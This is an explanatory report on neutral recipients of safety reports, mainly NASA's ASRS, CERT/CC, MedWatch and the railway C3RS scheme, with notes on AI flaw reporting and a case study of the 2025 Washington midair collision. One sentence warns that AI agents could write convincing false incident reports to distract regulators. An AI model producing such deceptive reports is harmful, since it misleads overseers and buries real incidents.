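# Neutral third-party recipients of safety reports: aviation, medicine, software and AI

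## What a neutral recipient of safety reports does

A neutral recipient of safety reports collects warnings about dangerous products or practices, but neither makes the products nor punishes the people involved. Aviation, medicine and software each have a long-standing channel of this kind, or one close to it. In the United States, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm from medical products through its MedWatch programme. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of software vulnerabilities to the companies that can fix them. The channels for artificial intelligence are newer and less settled. How well the older designs suit AI depends on what the recipient does and for whom.

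People need a neutral recipient when they notice a danger in a system they did not build. A security researcher might find a way into a payroll program, or a customer might discover that a bank's chatbot will reveal other people's balances. An outsider in this position has four obvious options, each with a drawback.

Whoever finds a fault can report it to the maker. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that the maker is usually best placed to correct the fault at its origin. But the maker may ignore the report. CERT/CC often meets companies with no process for receiving reports, some because they are small or new, others because they know their traditional products well but know little about internet security. A company that acts on a report may still keep the matter quiet. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes makers that tell only their own customers,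 or nobody, to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press.

A regulator has powers that the finder lacks, including the power to punish, which matters most when the report contains the reporter's own mistake. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries and point out that a voluntary system for learning would fail if it asked responsible parties to report straight to a regulator and fear of fines deterred them. WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) describes the same effect in hospitals, where staff stop admitting mistakes if managers use a death to track down and punish a nurse or doctor, and the source of danger remains for the next patient. A finder who has done nothing wrong has less to fear from a regulator, but a researcher who has probed somebody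 else's system may still fear a lawsuit. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, call legal protection for good-faith security researchers essential.

Publication warns users, lets other researchers confirm the finding and puts pressure on the maker. It may also give attackers a working method before a fix exists. CERT/CC describes a middle course, in which the finder publishes enough for users to take precautions but holds back the technical details and the code that demonstrates the attack.

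Finally, the finder can tell no one. CERT/CC knows of no requirement that finders report to the affected company. It says finders may stay silent because they are busy, the code is somebody else's problem, or the product is near the end of its life. Some finders stay quiet on purpose, hoping no attacker will notice the same weakness. Someone else can still find it, and it is hard to know how often staying quiet works, since these cases are hidden by definition.

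A fifth option is to report to a neutral recipient. CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* suggests that the reasons for doing so are mostly practical. The finder may be new to the process, have no time to follow the case through, or have found a problem that affects many companies at once. Sometimes the finder and maker are in a dispute over whether the problem is real or when to publish. Neutrality itself is needed only in these disputes, and CERT/CC claims no more than "relative neutrality". In the other situations, the finder mainly needs an experienced helper.

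### Hazards, near misses, incidents, vulnerabilities and flaws

A hazard, such as a loose carpet on a staircase, is a set of conditions that may lead to harm, whether or not harm has happened. If somebody trips on the carpet but catches the handrail, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the person falls and breaks a wrist, that is an incident, an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy.

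A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use, such as a front-door lock that opens with a plastic card. Longpre and colleagues define hazards and vulnerabilities the same way, but note that safety engineers use the first term and security specialists the second. The difference matters for a reporting channel because a notice about a hazardous stair carpet helps everyone who uses the stairs, while a notice about a weak lock also helps burglars. Vulnerability reports therefore often call for an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy in which the maker can prepare a repair.

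In AI, "flaw" is the broadest term and covers any condition or behaviour that allows a safety, security or similar policy to be violated. A recipe chatbot that recommends almonds to a user who has just mentioned a nut allergy has a flaw, even though there is no attacker and the user may not have been harmed yet. The definition comes from Longpre and colleagues and closely follows CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, but covers safety and other undesirable effects as well as security.

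Definitions of "incident" vary. WHO includes hazards and near misses, and Wei and Heim include near misses, but the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already occurred. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the same split across AI incident databases and laws, and list the boundary between incident and near miss as an unsolved problem.

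A channel that accepts only reports of completed harm will turn away reports of near misses, which can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and had narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed to tell pilots at other airlines.

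### Six jobs

A reporting channel can do up to six things: receive reports, protect the reporter, triage the reports, pass them to those who can act, publish lessons and compel action. These tasks need different skills and powers, so several bodies often share them.

A neutral recipient can take in reports only if the people who find flaws know that the channel exists. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know of the channels open to them, or could not tell which one applied to a given flaw.

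Protection for reporters takes several forms. Wei and Heim distinguish open reporting, confidential reporting (the recipient knows the reporter's name but keeps it private) and anonymous reporting (nobody knows the name). Anonymity gives the reporter the most cover, but it can leave the recipient unable to ask follow-up questions. Only three of the 12 AI-related reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allowed anonymous reports. A recipient can also de-identify a report by removing everything that could reveal who sent it or whom it concerns. At ASRS, a safety analyst does this while keeping the pertinent details of the event. A waiver of sanction is a regulator's promise not to penalize a violation that somebody reported under set conditions, so a recipient without enforcement powers cannot offer one on its own.

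Triage, the sorting of reports by validity, urgency and who must act, limits how much most channels can handle in practice. ASRS generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. CERT/CC may decline a valid report because the problem is minor or for lack of staff or time. WHO says that so few health systems learn well from their mistakes partly because they cannot properly investigate the volume of reports. AI may make this worse. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI agents could write convincing false reports, which attackers could use to distract regulators from real incidents.

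A report then has to reach someone who can act on it. ASRS sends alerts to organisations with authority over the aircraft, airport or procedure, and leaves them to evaluate the problem and decide how to correct it. A coordinator goes further by contacting every affected maker and agreeing a date for publication. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of AI flaw reports do not share them with other groups by default, so a researcher whose discovery affects five developers may have to report it five times.

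Publishing lessons reaches people whom an alert would not, including pilots or programmers who have not yet encountered the problem, but its effect is easy to overestimate. WHO observes that new guidelines, one-off training and alerts have been relatively weak ways of changing practice in other high-risk settings, and that health systems have been better at spotting patterns in reports than at using them to make care safer.

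ASRS and CERT/CC have no legal authority to order a repair. CERT/CC can still put pressure on a company, because it generally aims to publish the vulnerability 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker. The date is negotiable, but it gives a reluctant company a reason to start work.

No single body has to do all six jobs, and there is a good argument against trying. Wei and Heim found that few systems aim both to learn from events and to hold somebody accountable for them, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. Learning benefits from candour, and therefore from protection for reporters, while accountability requires names, evidence and penalties. They suggest building separate systems with one goal each. A warning can then get lost between the body that receives it and the body that can act on it, so the link between the two needs as much care as the intake form.

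### Independent of whom?

"Independent" can mean independent of the maker, the enforcer or the reporter's employer, and a channel may be independent of one but not the others.

A recipient independent of the maker protects a report from the company's interest in playing it down. Many software and AI companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, but these lack that protection because the reports go to the company. CERT/CC's *Coordinator* adds that a bounty programme does not in itself create the internal processes needed to handle reports.

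Independence from the enforcer protects people who fear a penalty. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules and pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA runs the system and receives the reports. An enforcer can evidently fund a neutral reporting system, as long as another organization receives the reports.

MedWatch is not a fully neutral recipient because it is not independent of the enforcer: the FDA regulates the products that people report. Unlike ASRS and CERT/CC, the FDA can use its own legal powers to act on a report. Whether this deters people from reporting probably depends on who they are, since a pilot who reports a wrong altitude may be admitting a violation, while a patient who reports a side effect is not.

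A recipient's independence from the reporter's employer matters when the employer would rather not know about a problem or wants to keep it from others. It also affects the quality of the analysis. WHO notes that when a hospital report rests on one staff member's account and a little local fact-finding, the incident's cause is too often "a matter of local opinion". An outside evaluator can also lack independence if a developer is its client and a non-disclosure agreement limits what it may say. Employees who report on their own AI company depend largely on whistleblower law, though some channels also accept their reports.

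### Who stands outside an AI developer

The developer is the company that trained the model. At least six kinds of finder are outside the developer, and each has only a partial view. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, and an evaluator is one that tests models for dangerous behaviour.

| Outside finder | What they can usually see | What they usually cannot see |
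|---|---|---|
| User | Their own conversations and tasks, and what went wrong in them | Whether other users get the same result |
| Researcher | Failures they can repeat, sometimes in several developers' models | How often the failure happens in ordinary use |
| Cloud provider | Accounts, computing load and network traffic on its machines | What the work is for, and its effects elsewhere |
| Deployer | Its own logs, settings and customer complaints | How the developer trained the model, and whether other deployers have the same problem |
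| Evaluator | Behaviour under test conditions, sometimes before release | Behaviour after release, in settings nobody tested |
| Victim | The harm itself | Which model was involved, or whether AI played any part |

Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread across cloud providers, deployers, the makers of connected applications and the people affected. Automated monitoring is not enough to solve this, since they cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. Where harm is thinly spread, detection may rest entirely on the people who suffer it. Those people are also the least able to supply the technical details developers need, and those who never used the system may know none of them. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that, to fix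 a fault, they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

Studies in aviation and medicine offer some evidence that it is worth accepting reports from minor sources. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one main system. Air traffic staff supplied only 7 per cent of all reports, but they added information to another 7 per cent that others had already submitted. A study of one emergency room found that health workers identified most new incidents, while patients, families and the hospital's risk managers identified others. Neither study concerns AI, but together they suggest that a channel open to only one kind of source would miss some events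 and collect less information about others.

Reporting channels differ in four ways. The first is who may report, and in particular whether the channel accepts a warning from someone with no technical knowledge and no contract with the maker. The second is what reporters gain, which may be protection from a penalty, money, help with a difficult company or only the hope that somebody will fix the problem. The third is who reads the report, who else receives it and whether the reporter hears back. The fourth is who must act. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) looked at the civil-society databases that accept a broad range of AI incidents and found no mechanism that committed any government or company to respond.

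## NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

People in aviation tell ASRS what went wrong, often including their own mistakes. In return, the FAA promises leniency and NASA does not disclose their names. The FAA first tried to run a reporting program without NASA, but it lasted less than a year.

### From a crash in 1974 to a system in 1976

The idea of a national incident reporting system is older than the crash that led to one. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with data to the end of 2023, traces it to the Second World War, when the armed forces and the aviation industry came to value voluntary reports. The need for a national system came up again in 1958, at the hearings on the creation of the FAA. There was still no such system in December 1974, when the crew of TWA Flight 514 descended too early, to 1,800 feet. Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, recounts that all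 92 people on board died in the crash and that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier.

Accounts differ on who received United's warning. According to NASA's briefing, it stayed inside the company. Connell, who directed ASRS at the time, told a conference that the FAA had also received it, but that there was no method of passing it on to TWA and other airlines (Connell, 2017, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*). If Connell is right, the FAA already had the warning when the TWA crew flew into the mountain.

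The FAA first tried to collect reports itself, under terms set out in its circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* of 9 May 1975. In it, the agency admitted that many people probably kept quiet about incidents because they feared enforcement action. It had also learned from an earlier programme on near midair collisions that people's willingness to report depended largely on whether the FAA could keep their names secret. So it offered to waive discipline for everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days, except in cases of reckless operation, crime, gross negligence, wilful misconduct or an accident.

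The weak point was that reports went to FAA headquarters in Washington. Reporters had to tick a box on the form to ask for anonymity, and the FAA promised it only as far as the law allowed. A pilot who had strayed off course therefore had to send a signed admission to the agency that could suspend his certificate.

In August 1975, less than four months after the programme began, the FAA signed an agreement for NASA to receive and analyse the reports instead. Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's later explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". NASA knew aviation and had no power to punish pilots. Its specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and with each other, designed the system at the Ames Research Center in California. It opened on 15 April 1976.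 The FAA reimburses NASA for running the system, but according to Connell, NASA itself pays for the director, partly to protect the system's independence.

### One report, step by step

Suppose an airline's first officer misreads a chart and lets the aircraft descend 300 feet below the altitude the controller assigned. Nobody is hurt, and that evening she decides to report it.

She fills in a form on paper or online. NASA has separate versions for controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone crews, and a general one for pilots and everyone else. Most of the form is boxes to tick about the weather, the airspace, the phase of flight and her experience. NASA asks for the type of aircraft but tells her not to give its registration or flight number. She then describes what happened in her own words.

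The reporter writes her name, address and telephone numbers on the identification strip at the top of the form, along with the date, time and type of event. NASA stamps the strip with the date of receipt and posts it back to her. NASA's *Electronic Report Submission (ERS)* tells people who file online to allow at least 14 days for the strip to arrive, and suggests not saving the report on a company computer.

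Two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they first check whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA does not protect the reporter in either case. It leaves the names on these reports and sends those about crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and those about accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents. The form has a warning in capital letters not to use it for either.

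If the first officer's report points to an urgent danger, such as a misleading chart, the analysts can issue an alert at this stage without naming her. They also look for other reports of the same event, which her captain or the controller who noticed the wrong altitude may have filed, and combine any they find with hers into a single record.

NASA gives every report a broad category, but its analysts choose only some for detailed coding and the public database. Connell lists five kinds of event that they always choose: near midair collisions, flight towards terrain, critical equipment problems, critical conflicts on the ground and loss of control. While coding a report, an analyst may telephone the person who filed it to ask what they meant.

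Then NASA removes the identifying details. Hooey describes this as manual work that depends on the context. An unusual aircraft at a small airport, for example, might identify its crew as well as a name would. The analysts remove references to people and companies and make the date and time less exact. NASA keeps no copy of the identification strip and destroys the original report, both paper and electronic. The FAA stated in 2021 that NASA had never had a breach of confidentiality. Once the strip is gone, later researchers with new questions cannot contact the reporter.

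The remaining information can reach other people in several ways. NASA sends urgent information in an Alert Bulletin to an organisation with the authority to act, and less urgent information in a For Your Information notice. It discusses some of these bulletins and notices in a monthly teleconference with the FAA and others. The coded record goes into a database that anyone can search, and NASA counts more than 420,000 searches since 2006. Some reports also appear in CALLBACK, a monthly NASA bulletin that has been published since 1979 and now typically gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. Government agencies can ask for a quick analysis of a topic and usually get one within ten working days.

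In one of Connell's examples, a single account explained an evacuation that a mechanical inspection alone probably would not have explained, because nothing had broken. An Airbus captain had parked at the gate when the cockpit display showed a smoke warning for the rear cargo compartment. The crew discharged the fire extinguisher and evacuated the aircraft. The smoke was insecticide, which ground staff at that airport routinely sprayed without telling the crew.

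### The waiver of sanction

The first officer has two separate protections. The first is a federal regulation that forbids the FAA from using her report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA may still open a case without her report if it learns about the wrong altitude from somebody else, such as the controller.

For that situation there is a waiver of sanction, which the FAA sets out in Advisory Circular 00-46F, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA will neither fine her nor suspend her certificate if she meets these conditions:

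- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
- No earlier FAA enforcement action has found that she committed a violation in the five years before the event.
- She can prove that she sent a report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when she knew or should have known about it.

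A reporter can show the FAA the stamped strip to prove that she filed a report, without revealing what she wrote or needing NASA to confirm anything about her.

Even when the waiver spares someone who filed a report the penalty, the FAA can still make a formal finding that she broke the rules. On a plain reading of the circular, that finding would count against her under the five-year condition. She could still send NASA as many reports as she liked, but she could not expect the waiver to spare her another penalty soon afterwards. The waiver covers only FAA penalties, so it does not stop an employer from disciplining her.

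Air traffic controllers can report to ASRS, but most of their protection comes from the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which the FAA runs for its own staff. The ASRS waiver does not apply to controllers covered by ATSAP. A committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials decides whether to accept each ATSAP report, and the FAA cannot use an accepted report as the basis for discipline. The committee rejects reports that appear to involve gross negligence, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood.

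One objection is that the waiver rewards carelessness. A pilot who misreads a chart and files a report keeps flying, while one who makes the same mistake but does not know to file may lose a certificate for a month. The objection has some merit, because a violation can be both careless and inadvertent. People also have the strongest reason to file when they suspect that somebody has already noticed the violation, so they file partly to protect themselves.

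Pilots who plan to be careless cannot rely on the program's protection from FAA penalties. It does not cover deliberate violations, accidents or incompetence, and a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years cannot use it. The 1975 version was easier to exploit because one person's report protected everyone involved and there was no five-year condition. In return for offering this protection, the FAA learns why errors happen. For example, a pilot can report that two lines on a chart were easy to confuse, when radar would show only that the aircraft was 300 feet too low.

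The FAA argues that filing a report shows a "constructive attitude", which will tend to prevent future violations, but the circular offers no evidence for this. A stronger argument is that most small errors never come to the FAA's attention, so the agency gives up relatively few penalties and may learn about many errors it would otherwise have missed.

### Reports, staff and alerts

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 408 every working day. By April 2026 the total since 1976 had passed 2.3 million. NASA says that ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of these, general aviation pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, controllers 266 and mechanics 260.

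NASA says the reporting system's staff have a combined total of more than 600 years of aviation experience and 175,000 flying hours. The briefing doesn't give the number of analysts or the annual cost. Wiles reports that some people in aviation worried about funding cuts in 2025, when the government asked for comments on the system, though officials told the pilots' association AOPA that this was a routine review.

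NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, about one for every 280 reports. In the ten years to 2023, a quarter of the alerts concerned the condition and upkeep of airports, and aircraft systems were the next largest named category.

The usefulness of an alert depends on the response to it, and the best evidence on responses is Connell's figures for 2007 to 2016. ASRS issued 2,100 alerts in those years and received 887 responses, or about 42 per 100 alerts. Connell gives a response rate of 47.6 per cent and does not explain the difference.

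| What the organisation replied | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| It took action because of the alert | 21% |
| It had started to act before the alert arrived | 15% |
| It had started to act because of the alert but had not finished | 12% |
| It agreed with the alert but saw no problem | 7% |
| It was still investigating | 4% |
| It agreed on the facts but could not solve the problem | 3% |
| It disputed the facts | 21% |
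| The alert contained too little information to act on | 13% |
| The matter was outside its jurisdiction | 3% |
| The alert was for information only | 1% |

Connell counts the first six rows as positive, which gives 62 per cent. That is generous, because it includes organisations that saw no problem and others that had already started work. Organisations credited the alert with a change, finished or under way, in only 33 per cent of the responses. If each response concerned a different alert, that is about 290 alerts, or one in seven of those issued. The true share could be higher, since some organisations may have acted without replying. However, the organisations were describing their own actions, and Connell does not mention any later check.

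Confidentiality may also explain why the 13 per cent wanted more information, because details that would help an airline find a fault, such as the exact flight, can also identify the pilot.

Most of the successes NASA cites in its briefing are small, quick fixes. Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a faded cross that marked a closed area, and move it closer to the runway edge. The FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and promised to correct them. In each case, one organisation was responsible for the problem and the repair was cheap. NASA also claims a part in much larger changes, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments and the development of collision-warning equipment. Other people worked on these too, and NASA does not try to measure its share. It concedes that the number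 of accidents ASRS has prevented is "unknowable".

### Why reports cannot give an accident rate

The number of reports depends on how often something happens and on how likely people are to report it:

reports = events × probability of reporting

The number of reports ASRS receives depends on both how many errors pilots make and how often they report them, so the count alone can't show whether flying has become safer. If pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in a year and report one in ten, NASA receives 100 reports. If they make 500 the next year and report one in five, NASA still receives 100, although pilots made half as many errors.

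The probability that someone reports an event can change for reasons unrelated to danger. ASRS received 45,603 reports in 2007 and 91,970 in 2016, which does not mean that flying became twice as hazardous. Airlines with their own reporting programmes can forward copies to NASA, for example, so the total can rise when more airlines do this. The total fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Even if every event were reported, calculating a rate would also require the number of flights.

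People who file reports also differ from those who don't. Unlike a passenger, a pilot who may have broken a rule has the waiver as a reason to report. Pilots sent more than two-thirds of the reports in February 2026 and controllers sent 3 per cent, but these shares do not show how many problems each group causes. The number of reports per event also varies, from none to several.

Hooey quotes the view of Charles Billings, one of the founders of ASRS, that the value of incident reports lies in careful study of the stories people tell, not in the number of events. A single credible report can establish that a hazard exists and suggest how it works. A count of separate events can also set a minimum, since at least that many people thought something was worth reporting. Estimating how often the hazard occurs requires someone to combine the reports with another source, such as radar.

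### The collision near Washington National Airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the airliner and the three on the helicopter died. The collision is a hard test for safety reporting in general, because people had reported the hazard to several systems for years.

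*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes how the collision happened. The helicopter was flying south at night along Route 4, a helicopter route that followed the river past the airport. The airliner was approaching from the south when the controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33, which took them across the river. The controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner. They said they had it in sight and asked for "visual separation", in which the pilot takes responsibility for seeing and avoiding the other aircraft. The controller agreed. About 20 seconds before the collision, he told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but a radio transmission from the helicopter blocked part of the message. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

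According to the NTSB's final report on the accident, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter on the route at the permitted maximum of 200 feet over the river's eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal path to runway 33. The gap was smaller farther out over the water, and the route had no defined side boundaries to keep helicopters near the shore.

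#### What the data had shown

ASRS held only a small part of the evidence, much less than other systems did. The NTSB searched the ASRS database for close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport and found 33 reports from 1988 to 2024, fewer than one a year.

| Source | Period | What it held on traffic near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 reports of close calls between planes and helicopters | Anyone |
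| FAA's Near Midair Collision System | 1987–March 2021 | 30 reports, not all involving helicopters | Anyone until 2021, then the FAA |
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between planes and helicopters | Each airline, and a national data-sharing programme |
| Controllers' voluntary reports (ATSAP) | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 such reports | The FAA and the data-sharing programme |
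| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 such reports | The FAA and the data-sharing programme |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | None | The Army |
| Collision warnings recorded on airliners | 2021–2024 | 5,328 traffic alerts and 78 instructions to climb or descend, all because of helicopters | Each airline, and the data-sharing programme |
| Radar data | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 passes within one nautical mile and 400 feet of height, including 85 within 1,500 feet and 200 feet of height | The FAA and the data-sharing programme |

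The table also shows why reports cannot give a rate. For the same airport, airline pilots sent their companies about 18 reports a year on this subject, while the ASRS database has fewer than one a year. Most of the 15,214 passes in the radar data were not near misses, though the 85 closest are more alarming. The radar data also do not indicate whether pilots had accepted visual separation.

ASRS received few reports, but when the NTSB individually read 13 from 2010 to 2024, it found most of the elements of the later accident. Pilots complained that controllers had not warned them about helicopters. Controllers described the strain of handling planes and helicopters at the same time, as the controller was doing on the night of the collision. A pilot on the way to runway 33 wrote that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing his aircraft and then seemed to turn straight towards it. A tower supervisor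 reported a helicopter at 800 feet where the limit was 200. In April 2024 an airline captain described a helicopter about 300 feet below him that he never saw and no controller had mentioned. He was landing on a different runway, but he suggested better separation between landing aircraft and helicopters on the river.

These reports look more like a prediction in hindsight, because the investigators knew which airport to search for and what to look for. ASRS analysts in 2024 were handling about 400 new reports a day from the whole country, and one report a year about helicopters near Washington would not have stood out. Radar could have established how often aircraft came close, but the NTSB's account gives no reason to think that ASRS alone could have done so.

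#### Who had it and why nobody acted

The data-sharing programme in the table is Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The FAA oversees it, and the research organisation MITRE combines data from more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines. No organisation was better placed to identify the overall risk. ASIAS had identified some risk over two bridges on the river, but not next to the airport.

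One reason was that ASIAS relied on collision-avoidance instructions, which pilots do not receive near the ground. Airliners carry a system that first warns pilots about nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. It does not give those instructions below 900 feet, because a pilot who followed them that low might hit something. Helicopters on the route beside the airport had to stay at or below 200 feet, so landing planes met them far below that cut-off. The system still gave the earlier traffic warnings at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them for analysis.

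FAA analysts compared airports without separating helicopters from other traffic, which hid the helicopter risk. By that measure Washington looked slightly safer than most, with 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights against a national average of 21.7. The FAA also had radar systems that could have counted close passes directly, but it did not routinely add up their results, and it had no standard definition of a close pass.

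Helicopter operators knew even less, because nobody routinely told the Army or civilian operators when one of their helicopters had set off an airliner's warning. The Army also did not monitor flight data for altitude violations. Department of Defense policy required it to, but an Army official told the NTSB that there was no funding for the monitoring. A later radar analysis found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights through the northern part of Route 4, where the collision happened, had exceeded the height limit at least once. The Army battalion that regularly flew there had no hazard reports on file about the routes.

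PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner, reviewed its own data and ASIAS data every month. It had identified dangers on the ground at the airport but not a heightened risk of collision with helicopters. The pilots' and controllers' unions told the NTSB that they had not learned of such a risk from safety data either.

Confidentiality contributed to this. Pilots' reports to airlines stay out of public view, which encourages pilots to write them, and ASIAS shares only combined data with its members. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB could request ASIAS data only about specific airline accidents, and only with the ASIAS board's approval. ASRS instead removes names from its reports and publishes them. At Washington, ASRS had few reports, and outsiders could not read the systems that had many.

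But missing data cannot fully explain the failure, because some people at the airport saw the danger. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports from NTSB records that after a near miss in 2013, the tower's controllers proposed moving the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport further east. A former union representative said FAA managers had rejected the proposal. The idea came up again several times, but the tower's operations manager testified that it never went ahead because the military relied on the routes for national security. Price (2026), who led the NTSB's work on safety data, likewise found in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that a helicopter working group had made proposals about Route 4 that the FAA had not adopted.

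Some staff may have stopped trying to report safety problems. A former quality-control specialist at the tower told the NTSB that managers often discouraged reports of aircraft getting too close because they made the tower "look bad". She said she had repeatedly raised safety problems and suffered retaliation for it. This is one person's account, but Price also lists fear of retaliation among the NTSB's findings about the FAA's air traffic organisation. Protection from a fine or suspension does not help much against a hostile manager.

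In the finding of probable cause quoted in Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, the NTSB blamed the FAA for failing to look at data, and also for the placement of the route, the "failure to act on recommendations" and an overreliance on visual separation to keep traffic moving.

More ASRS reports, or an ASRS alert, might not have persuaded FAA managers to move helicopter Route 4, which they had already refused to do. A faded marking at Los Angeles has one owner, who can repaint it without asking anyone else, but moving the route meant weighing the needs of the Army, police and medical helicopters against those of the airlines. NASA could have sent the managers another warning, but it could not have required them to explain or review their decision.

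The FAA restricted helicopters around the airport immediately after the collision. On 14 March 2025, three days after an urgent NTSB recommendation, the FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. The controllers had first asked it to move the route more than a decade earlier.

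## The aviation model tried on railways and in hospitals

NASA has also received confidential safety reports from railway workers and from staff at veterans' hospitals, under two schemes modelled on ASRS. Congress later set up a different system for American hospitals, which keeps safety reports out of court.

### How a railway report works

In 2002 staff at the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, noticed that accidents from human error had shown no major improvement in ten years. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) explains that the agency's accident database recorded what had happened but not why. Workers had reason not to explain, because managers were used to disciplining people who broke rules. Under a 1908 law, injured railway workers also had to prove that the railway was negligent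 to get compensation, and they received less the more they were to blame.

The Federal Railroad Administration began the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) as a pilot program in 2007 and still pays for it. A "close call" is an unsafe event or condition that could have led to something worse. NASA has received more than 30,000 C3RS reports since 2011.

A train driver who misses a temporary speed restriction usually has 48 hours or three business days to send NASA a report. NASA's analysts process it much as they would an ASRS report, but then send the de-identified version to a peer review team at the driver's railway. The team, typically made up of managers, union representatives and an FRA official, works out why the event happened and recommends corrective actions to the railway.

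An engineer who reports is protected from discipline only if her railway has signed an agreement with the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), and usually with the unions too. According to the FRA's *FAQs*, each railway negotiates its own version of a model agreement, which sets out who is eligible, where the scheme applies and when a report is protected. NASA does not sign these agreements and treats every report as confidential, whether or not an agreement covers the sender.

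C3RS gives wider protection than ASRS, whose waiver does not stop an airline from disciplining a pilot. A railway that joins C3RS promises not to discipline an engineer who reports an event, and the FRA promises not to take enforcement action. Neither promise applies if the event injured someone, released hazardous material or involved a crime, drugs or a deliberate violation.

Federal Railroad Administration rules normally require a railway to revoke the certificate of an engineer or conductor who breaks certain operating rules. Railways in the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) used to have to obtain and renew an exemption from this requirement. The agency's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026) made the exemption permanent for events that both NASA and the peer review team accept.

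The team can therefore also find an event ineligible after NASA has accepted the report, for example if it learns that a manager saw the violation happen. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority asked the FRA to let NASA alone decide eligibility. The FRA refused because the team may have information that NASA lacked, though it said that such reversals are unusual.

De-identification is also harder when the readers work with the reporter. On a railway with a dozen employees, almost any detail could identify her. The Federal Railroad Administration has therefore tested a version for very small railways in which an outside body, the Short Line Safety Institute, analyses the reports and sends the results to all of these railways in a newsletter. The agency's *C3RS Demonstration with SLSI Serving in the Role of the Peer Review* (2024) describes the test.

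### What the evaluations found

Ranney and colleagues followed four pilot sites for five years each: parts of two freight railways, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, and two passenger railways, Amtrak and New Jersey Transit. They compared accident records, interviews and staff surveys over time and reported the results without naming the sites.

Derailments fell at three of the four sites, by 41, 30 and 20 per cent. At the site with the 30 per cent fall, injuries also fell by 18 per cent. Disciplinary hearings became less common at two sites, and workers at all four described the safety culture more favourably.

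These changes are large, but the study cannot establish that C3RS caused them. Nobody assigned railways to the scheme at random, and a management willing to try it may have been improving safety in other ways. At the second site the reductions apply only to periods when staff used the system heavily, and managers may also have been more attentive to safety then. The evaluators chose suitable measures separately for each site, which makes it easier to find an improvement somewhere. Some of the reductions in derailments were not statistically significant. The FRA paid for the study, and one of its employees was an author.

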